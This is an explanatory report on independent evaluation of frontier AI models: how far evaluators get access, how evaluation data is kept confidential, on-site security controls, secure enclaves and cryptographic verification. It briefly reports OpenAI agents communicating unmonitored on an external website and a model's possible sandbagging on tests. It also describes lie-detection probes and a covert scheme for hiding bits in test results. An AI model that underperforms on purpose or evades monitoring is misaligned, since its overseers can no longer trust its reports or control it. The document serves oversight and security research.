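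Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, accusing her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three researchers denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. OpenAI answered the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

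Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what it says the three did. Even on Korbak's account, the information went to an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, which is very different from giving it to a competitor. A developer can reasonably object if an employee shows an evaluator material that the developer's agreement with the evaluator doesn't cover. But employees can follow that limit only if they know what it is, so a developer should write down what its contact person may share and who can approve sharing anything else.

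The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI did not, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check. If that happened, evaluators would learn less, and their reports would not show it.

### Keeping test questions from developers

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the model then scores well without being more capable in general. In a safety test, the developer could train the model to refuse the dangerous requests on the list but still answer similar ones.

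The best-known dispute over such secrecy concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI produced it, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid email and common online editors. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that earlier models had scored less than 2%. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

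A contractor on the project complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. The contractor also wrote that most people had believed only Epoch AI would hold the questions and answers. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 in a way designed to make it look closer to human-level intelligence than it was.

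Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them all, and could see the solutions except for those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing to hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but did not do so consistently.

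Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Several readers of the LessWrong post wanted the promise in writing, but one of the benchmark's contributors was not sure a written promise would be reassuring and asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it. Others argued that training was only part of the problem, because a company that can run the test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the problems.

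Later results give some evidence on the first worry. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest problems, called Tier 4, it solved 25% of those OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, it should have done consistently better on those problems. The results are therefore evidence against such training, but weak evidence, because Epoch AI had held back just 20 of the Tier 4 problems. They do not address the second worry, because using the scores to choose better training methods would have improved OpenAI's models both on the problems it could see and on those it couldn't.

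Even if OpenAI kept its word, the arrangement was unfair to its competitors. Epoch AI was ranking their models on a test that OpenAI had paid for and owned, and they could not study the problems. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing to let any developer own the questions, or by giving every developer the same access. It can then check the results against a hidden portion that no developer has seen.

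This kind of secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting errors in the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of them.

Questions can also leak during the test if an evaluator sends them to a model running on the developer's computers and the developer logs them. Some developers offer a service that keeps no logs, but the evaluator has to trust that it works as promised.

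A developer can gain an advantage even without seeing the questions if the company that judges its models also supplies their training data. Bansal and Maini tested this with AI models in place of human workers. They trained one copy of a small model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the copies' replies to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39% of the time. Human judges may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that a firm like Scale could favour its customers' models unintentionally.

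### Calling bad news a trade secret

Suppose evaluators discover that A's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to break the rules. A would like to call this figure a trade secret, and could argue that it fits the definitions because A has kept it confidential and B could profit by showing it to A's customers. The EU directive's preamble also suggests that information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's financial interests or ability to compete. A court might well reject the argument, but a small evaluator may not be able to afford the litigation.

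The directive protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. That may not cover evaluators' most important findings, since a company can build a model that is dangerously good at hacking without having done anything wrong. The American definition contains no such exception, although another section of the same chapter protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or a lawyer. A confidentiality agreement can also forbid an evaluator to publish information that is not a trade secret. The agreement therefore has to include the right to publish unfavourable findings, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep enough editorial control to stop a developer from redacting findings just because they are unfavourable.

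One way to judge a claim of secrecy is to ask whether the information would help a competitor build a better model or only help it win customers. The design of A's monitoring system might help a competitor build a better model, while the share of attempts the system missed would only help it win customers from A. The two kinds of information can't always be separated, because explaining how the agents got past the monitoring may require describing the system. Flaws that attackers could exploit are a separate case, and A has good reason to ask for a delay in disclosing them until it has fixed them.

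Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason passes this test, though only METR could check it.

A developer can hide more by never showing the evidence to the evaluator. In a letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation and given them data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had provided so little. He did not allege that it had invoked trade secrecy, and it may have had other reasons, such as the need for quick results. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer tell the evaluator its specific reason whenever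 it refuses a request for information. The evaluator could then publish the refusals and the reasons, even where the information itself has to stay secret.

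## How much access evaluators need, and what each level exposes

When a developer refuses an evaluator's request, it may be hiding bad news or protecting a real secret. It is easier to tell which if both sides know what evidence the evaluator needs. To test whether a model will write malware, an evaluator needs little more than a way to send it requests. To test whether a company would notice its AI agents misbehaving, the evaluator needs to see the company's monitoring, which will probably also reveal other things a competitor would like to know.

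### Structured access

Under structured access, an evaluator uses a model or its records through defined, limited and logged channels. The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which is mainly about customers and describes a "controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" that the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Shevlane points out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing the file allows both, but a company that keeps it on its own servers and answers queries over the internet lets people use the model without giving them a copy.

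Shevlane divided the controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access only through OpenAI's interface.

He preferred this to handing out selected information, because it can't be taken back and can be passed on. For the same reason, structured access protects a model's weights much better than it protects anything an evaluator reads.

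Shevlane mentioned in passing that academics might run tests on a private model's internal workings at arm's length. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) extended the idea to outside research and evaluation in general, and proposed "minimal sufficient access", the least access an outsider needs to do the work.

### From queries to the inside of the company

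The lowest level of access, called black-box access, lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this much. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, show how it would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the method to judging software without reading or changing its code. An evaluator can't try every possible query, so she can find failures but can't show that there are none. She also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

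A developer can help evaluators by switching off the filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also show them the model's reasoning, which helps them tell whether a model that fails a task is unable or unwilling to do it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) gives the example of METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing o3's internal reasoning.

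The next level of access is fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further on her own examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that only seemed to be missing. Evaluators at this level may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 500 attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers might need hundreds of queries to notice, but one who sees log-probabilities can find the 0.002 probability with a single query.

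Such numbers can also reveal how the developer built the model. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next words from an internal list of 8,000 numbers. The scores can then vary in only 8,000 independent ways, however many queries the evaluator sends. If she collects the full scores from somewhat more than 8,000 queries, she can use linear algebra to count those ways and learn the width of the model's final layer, which developers often keep secret.

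White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internals, including its activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers inside the model as it handles a query, and gradients show how the output would change if those numbers or the weights changed. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters its users' politics. An evaluator who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With the activations, she can check whether the model represents a user's politics internally at all. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence that it won't flatter them than finding no flattery in the conversations.

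Even this access does not require a copy of the weights. The evaluator can send her test to the developer's servers and receive only the results, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. In one version, she writes and debugs her tests on a mock model that she can inspect completely, and the developer then runs them on the real one. Someone still has to decide which results are safe to return. A small sample of the weights is probably harmless, but the products of weights and activations might allow her to reconstruct the weights. A rule against sharing weights would therefore block some requests that are probably harmless and allow others that might expose the weights. Casper and colleagues want a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

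The deepest access is to the company itself, through its live systems, internal documents and staff.

The EU's code of practice says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access, without saying in detail what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels to fill the gap. It matches Access Level 1 to what the code calls "best practice", Level 2 to "the state of the art" and Level 3 to "more innovative" methods. This matching is the paper's own reading of the code, which does not contain the levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, also recommends a shared set of tiers.

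| Access | Proposed EU level | What an evaluator can find out | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model as customers will get it | Below Level 1 | Whether the model does dangerous things when asked, and how easily users can get round its safeguards | What the model can do before its launch; with enough saved answers, material for training its own model |
| Queries with safeguards off or reasoning visible | Level 1 | What the model could do if its safeguards failed; whether it is failing, refusing or holding back | The same, plus the model's reasoning, which is better training material than the answers alone |
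| Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Level 2 | Dormant abilities; more exact results from fewer queries | Details of the model's size and design; ways to defeat its safeguards |
| Activations, gradients and, at the extreme, weights | Level 3 | Signs of deception or hidden triggers that the answers do not show | Internal parameters and possibly the whole model; the make-up of the training data, if the developer discloses it |
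| Work inside the company | Not covered | Whether monitoring, permissions and procedures work in practice | Training methods, failed experiments, research plans and whatever staff mention |

The levels also specify how much time evaluators get and what they are told about the model. All three allow at least 20 business days, which the code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often given less. For example, outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Level 1 evaluator learns which topics the developer left out of the training data, while a Level 3 evaluator gets a detailed breakdown of the data and full reports of internal tests.

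When an evaluator has ties to a rival, information about a model may be a bigger problem than access to the model, because information is easier to remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper access to the model instead. It could combine Level 3 access to the model with Level 1 information, or answer some questions with only a yes or no. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator has to trust that it is true.

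### Access, data and computing power

Most people who argue about access assume that more is better without measuring how much better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this. They built artificial auditors called probes, small neural networks that each learn one audit task from labelled examples. They varied how far each probe's access reached into the audited model, how many queries it had, and how large it was, with size standing for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

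The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. If a model approves 60% of one group's applications and 45% of another's, the gap is 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it.

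In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one requested. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the final answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

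The third task was to detect lies by four large language models whose weights are public. With only text and log-probabilities, 3,000 transcripts gave an average score of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although for one of the four models, Mistral, deeper layers kept raising the score. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

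These results support giving evaluators only the access their question requires. An auditor measuring fairness could use extra queries instead of the model's internals, and one looking for lies may need access to only one layer. But the second task shows that an evaluator who has to allow for cheating by the developer needs more than final answers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

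The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on the kind they had been trained on and an average of 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra data often lowered scores on the other kinds, perhaps because it fitted the detectors more closely to the lies they were trained on. An evaluator who asks for activations to catch a model lying should therefore expect a score well below 0.99.

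The experiments also differ considerably from a real pre-deployment evaluation. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features each. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which real evaluators often lack, and none of the tasks involved dangerous capabilities. Still, access seems to be of little use without the means to use it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of AI models' time, according to Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

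### Security controls on site

On-site work has found weaknesses in developers' safeguards that remote testing would probably have missed, but developers need ways to limit what visiting evaluators see and take away. Most of the controls Charnock and colleagues recommend come from industries that have long had inspectors.

Suppose Farah will spend two weeks at Developer A's offices, testing whether A would notice one of its AI agents trying to copy data out of the company. Before she arrives, A checks her background, and the two sides agree in writing on what she will examine, what she must keep confidential and how she can request more access.

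On the first morning she hands in her phone and laptop, as visitors to American facilities for highly classified information do. A gives her a laptop it manages, so it can block memory sticks and personal email, and its files are never stored on a computer with weaker security than A's own.

Farah's account follows the principle of least privilege, so it gives her access only to what her task requires. She can read the monitoring records and run test agents, but she can't see the training records. European Central Bank inspectors similarly get read-only access to the systems they need. Farah's account expires at the end of the fortnight, so nobody has to remember to close it.

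Farah works in a lockable room away from teams unrelated to her work, which makes her less likely to overhear anything sensitive. An employee escorts her elsewhere in the building to keep her from wandering. Nuclear plants also escort all visitors in their protected areas, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep to agreed "strategic points".

The laptop and A's servers log which files she opens and what she runs. A can compare the logs with the agreed scope and cut off her access at once if, for example, someone uses her account at three in the morning to download source code.

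Finally, someone reviews her notes before they leave the building. Research centres that hold confidential health data screen material this way, releasing a table of averages but not a patient's record. A's lawyers could do the review, or an outside party could hold the notes in escrow, releasing them only on agreed conditions.

For the most sensitive material, A could use a clean room, as companies do in mergers. Two companies that plan to merge remain competitors until the deal closes, and the deal may fall through, so neither wants the other to see its prices and customer lists. They put this data in an isolated room or computer system, log everyone's access, and let no material out. The people inside can report a conclusion, such as how much the merger would save, without revealing the figures behind it. Courts use similar rules when experts read source code in patent suits. In A's clean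 room, Farah could read a list of every known flaw in the monitoring and report only how many A had left unrepaired for more than a month.

Ines took no files from A, so a managed laptop or a review of notes would not have stopped her. Least privilege might have stopped her if she could have done her evaluation without the training records. Otherwise, A would have had to rely on a confidentiality agreement and a cooling-off period. Charnock and colleagues point out that strong enough restrictions could make evaluators less of a risk, in some respects, than A's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

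### Security against independence

The case for on-site evaluation is strongest for documents and live systems, because giving remote evaluators access to them requires the developer to issue passwords or access keys that work over the internet. Stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and a leaked key can stay valid for months. Tlaie and Farrell list among the dangers of remote evaluation that someone will accidentally post a key publicly. They preferred on-site work for this reason, but in March 2025 they considered it not yet feasible because AI had no international inspectorate and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. The first voluntary visit took place a year later.

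Visiting the developer has a smaller advantage when evaluators test only the model, because de facto white-box access already keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A visit mainly helps with questions about the company itself.

The objection is that whoever controls every device and note also controls the evaluation. Suppose the team that runs A's monitoring reads Farah's logs each evening. On Tuesday the team sees that she is looking at overnight jobs, and it fixes a gap in how they are monitored before she tests them on Wednesday. The fix is welcome, but her report will describe better monitoring than A had before she came. The person reviewing her notes could remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding along with the secrets. Staff may say less when an escort is listening, or move awkward conversations to channels she can't read.

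A developer can also limit an evaluation through its scope. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation at OpenAI involved three researchers and seven questions agreed in advance. Charnock and colleagues accept that too much control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence. But they also point out that an evaluator on site can compare the documents with what she sees and what staff tell her. This makes her harder to mislead than an evaluator who sees only files, which are easier to alter than a whole workplace.

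European regulators have powers that private evaluators lack. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since the summer, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it and to anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Uuk supports this power because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. The regulation relies on the outside experts' duty of confidentiality, and on the Commission's check of their security arrangements before it appoints them, to protect the developer's secrets without those logs. However, if a secret did leak, the developer would have less evidence of who had taken it.

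Farah can't order A to switch off its logs, and A would be unwise to agree, particularly if she has ties to a rival. But unless an alarm goes off, A's security staff could keep the logs from the monitoring team, whose work she is testing, until she has finished. The reviewer of her notes could work from a short list of things to remove, such as code and training methods, and have to explain each removal. An outside lawyer could hold the original notes in escrow in case of a dispute. Farah would still depend on A's word that nobody on the monitoring team had looked at the logs early, so she should state in her report who could see them.

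## Secure enclaves and cryptographic testing

Farah had to trust A's assurance that nobody on the monitoring team had read her logs early. For tests of a model itself, a secure enclave can remove much of the need for that trust, because its hardware can run code on data that the machine's operator cannot read. A developer can load a secret model and an evaluator can load secret questions without either seeing what the other has loaded.

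### Running a secret test on a secret model

Suppose Lena wants to test Developer A's new model on 1,000 unpublished questions. Developer A won't give her the weights, partly because she used to work for Developer B, and she won't share the questions because Developer A might train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this situation.

Lena and A first agree on a program that will load the weights, put the questions to the model, grade the answers and send Lena a table of scores. As with de facto white-box access, she can prepare her code on a mock model.

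One of them then rents a suitable machine from a cloud company and starts the program in an enclave. It hardly matters which one, because the renter's only extra power is to switch the enclave off. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and never reveals, so someone who opened the machine and copied its memory would get scrambled data.

Before sending anything, Lena and A each ask for an attestation, a signed proof of which code the enclave is running. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs the hash with a private key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the program's source code is open, Lena and A can each build it and see whether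 the fingerprints match. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar check for a private chat service, in which the user's computer requests a signed report from both the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations.

If the fingerprints match, A encrypts the weights and Lena encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The program runs, the table goes to Lena, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its key.

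A's code for running the model may also be secret, and hidden code might copy Lena's questions. Trask and colleagues propose that A black out the secret parts. Software in the enclave then confirms that those parts use only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. These functions cannot send data out, however A combines them.

### What each side still has to trust

Neither side has to rely solely on the cloud company. This is useful because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and also build models, so the cloud company often competes with the developer being tested.

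Both sides have to trust the chip makers. If a chip's secrets leaked, or a manufacturer helped the cloud company cheat, someone could forge an attestation. The makers also don't let anyone else inspect the lowest layers of the chips' software. The rest of the software has to be free of serious bugs.

Lena also has to trust that A loaded the model it said it would. The enclave can give her a fingerprint of the weights, but she can use it only to check whether two files are the same. A has to be sure that the table of scores doesn't reveal any secrets.

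### Trials from 2024 to 2026

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without seeing it. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither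 organisation had put any real secrets at risk.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used a better model on slower hardware. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, after compressing its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The enclaves, in Amazon's cloud, had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU without an enclave. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

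GPUs that support enclaves remove most of this slowdown. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and has an interest in a good result. When Pour Demain used a tool that records the model's activations, the slowdown rose to about 33%.

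Most of that increase came from sending instructions to the GPU one at a time, rather than from the recording tool itself. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, which takes a single instruction from the main processor. The tool can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions, and the enclave encrypts each as it passes between the chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could avoid much of the delay by recording only the layers the evaluator wants. Even a third more computing time is reasonable for examining the internals of a model this size.

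In 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in its own cloud, in the first trial where both the developer and the testers had secrets to protect. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and came from a reserve set that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the secure enclave below 5%, but they take that figure from earlier work by Nvidia.

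AVERI had a distant tie to a competing developer through its head, who once worked at OpenAI. That tie mattered less for confidentiality because the enclave kept AVERI from accessing Gemini's weights.

The protection for the evaluators' prompts was weaker. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's August announcement of the trial, states that Google could not see the prompts, but the technical report makes a weaker claim. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI agreed to let it run without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, the company they were hiding the prompts from. The arrangement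 protects well against prompts slipping into training data by accident, but less well against a deliberate effort by Google to read them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also a small model that Google had already released. No published trial has yet used an enclave to test a leading developer's best model before launch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use. Trask and colleagues blame legal agreements and code review more than computing costs.

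### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) explains how this works for AI. First, A publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. When Lena sends a question, A returns the model's answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it.

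This prevents A from secretly swapping in a safer model during the test, and Lena does not need to trust a chip maker. But A has to read her question to answer it, so the proof does not keep her test secret. These methods also usually assume that the model's architecture is public, which many developers would not accept.

A short proof can cover billions of calculations because Lena checks them at random points. Many current systems use a method called sumcheck. Take the formula

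h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

and suppose A claims that its values add up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The values are 1, 1, 3 and 6.) A adds up the two values of y and sends Lena what is left, 2 + 7x. She puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they make 11.

Lena then picks a random x, say 5, for which 2 + 7x is 37. A now has to show that h(5, y), which is 11 + 15y, adds up to 37 over the two values of y. It does, because 11 + 26 = 37. Finally, Lena picks a random y, say 4, and confirms that 11 + 15y and the original formula both give 71.

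If A had falsely claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a different expression, such as 2 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false and true expressions would almost certainly give different values at a random x drawn from an enormous range. A would then have to justify a false total in the next round, and Lena would catch it at the last check. Each round halves the number of cases, so a sum over a billion cases takes only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the formula contains A's secret weights. Lena makes the last check against the commitment, and random numbers mask everything else she sees.

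Producing such a proof takes far longer than running the model. Sanjaya and colleagues needed 147.7 seconds to prove GPT-2's computation for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 processor cores. The same machine could run the model in 0.09 seconds. Their method makes proving up to 6.8 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run at the same time. An earlier system, zkLLM, was the first to prove the computation of a model with 13 billion parameters. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), it took just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens.

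Progress since then has been fast. *Sable*, published in November 2026, reports generating proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, though partly because of better hardware. For a much larger model, it reports a proving time of 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each active parameter (each parameter the model uses for that token). FlashProve, another new system, hides the model's weights, which Sable doesn't yet do.

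If that rate held for a model with 100 billion active parameters, each token would take 0.056 seconds to prove. A test of 1,000 questions, with 1,000 tokens per question and answer combined, would take about 16 hours on one H100, which would be practical before a launch. Proving is less promising for agent tests, which can run to millions of tokens, because FlashProve's figure comes from passages of 1,024 tokens and each token takes longer to prove as the passage gets longer.

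*Beyond Training* (September 2026) is more pessimistic. It describes the cost of proofs for frontier models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" and found that none of the four vendors it surveyed sold them. That cost assessment seems right for a service that must prove every answer to every customer, but an evaluator needs proofs for far fewer answers and can let the computation run overnight.

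Some faster proofs reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. It checks randomly chosen paths through the model and reveals the weights along them to the verifier. A developer worried about an evaluator's ties to rivals would have to limit how many of these proofs the evaluator could request.

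### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation hides both the weights and the questions without an enclave. In a common version, two separate servers compute on numbers that have been split at random between them. If one of A's weights is 7, the first server might get 61 and the second −54. These add up to 7, but neither number reveals anything by itself. Lena's questions are turned into numbers and split the same way. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its own parts. To multiply them, the servers must also exchange masked messages, which takes up much of the time because a model multiplies constantly.

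The method is secure only if the servers don't pool their parts. Many versions, including *FuseFSS* (2026), a design for GPUs, also assume that both servers follow the instructions. The method also doesn't show by itself that A supplied the right model.

Cryptographic testing is also very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites systems that take five to eight minutes per token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At five minutes per token, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly two years. Newer systems may be considerably faster, but an enclave adds only a few per cent to the normal running time.

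| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows which model ran | Yes, by the fingerprint of its weights | Yes, by the commitment | Not by itself |
| Depends on | The chip makers and the enclave's software | The mathematics and the software that applies it | Servers that don't pool what they hold |
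| Speed with a large language model | A few per cent slower; about a third slower with activations visible | From seconds to many minutes per answer | Minutes per token |

Only enclaves are practical today for secret tests on a large model. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for showing afterward that a developer did not swap the model.

### What the results can give away

All three methods release a result that may contain a secret, but the size of the result limits how much it can reveal. If Lena receives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, she gets at most 1,000 bits of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 16 trillion bits. She would have to repeat the test 16 billion times to extract the weights, so A needn't worry about losing them that way.

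A design choice contains much less information. Suppose A's model sends each token to some of its many sub-networks, called experts, and B wants to know how many. If there are eight plausible numbers, three bits are enough to convey the answer. A dishonest evaluator whose code could read the model's settings might hide those bits among 1,000 test results without anyone noticing. For example, the code could record the answers to the first three questions as yes-yes-no, whatever the model had replied, to stand for the seventh number on a list.

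Releasing less doesn't solve this. A total score between 0 and 1,000 can take 1,001 values, which is almost ten bits. Rounded to the nearest 10%, it can take 11 values, or about three and a half bits, which is still enough. A "pass" or "fail" is one bit, but three tests would give three bits. To protect its design choices, A has to read the evaluator's code or prevent the code from accessing the settings.

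An honest result can also reveal such a secret. If Lena's questions vary in length and the scores drop sharply above a certain length, B can infer something about how A trained the model to handle long documents. Ines learned at A that a promising technique had failed, and one bit is enough to convey that.

The calculation changes greatly if the evaluator takes activations out of the enclave. If each layer of a 100-layer model produces 8,000 16-bit numbers per token, the model produces 12.8 million bits per token. A million tokens would then give 12.8 trillion bits, nearly as many as the weights hold. A could no longer rule out a serious leak on the basis of size, even though the activations would not simply be a copy of the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a summary of Pour Demain's design, therefore proposes controls on what leaves the enclave and an interface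 that provides useful measurements without the raw weights. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but developers and evaluators still have to build and test the interface and controls.

### What enclaves leave unsolved

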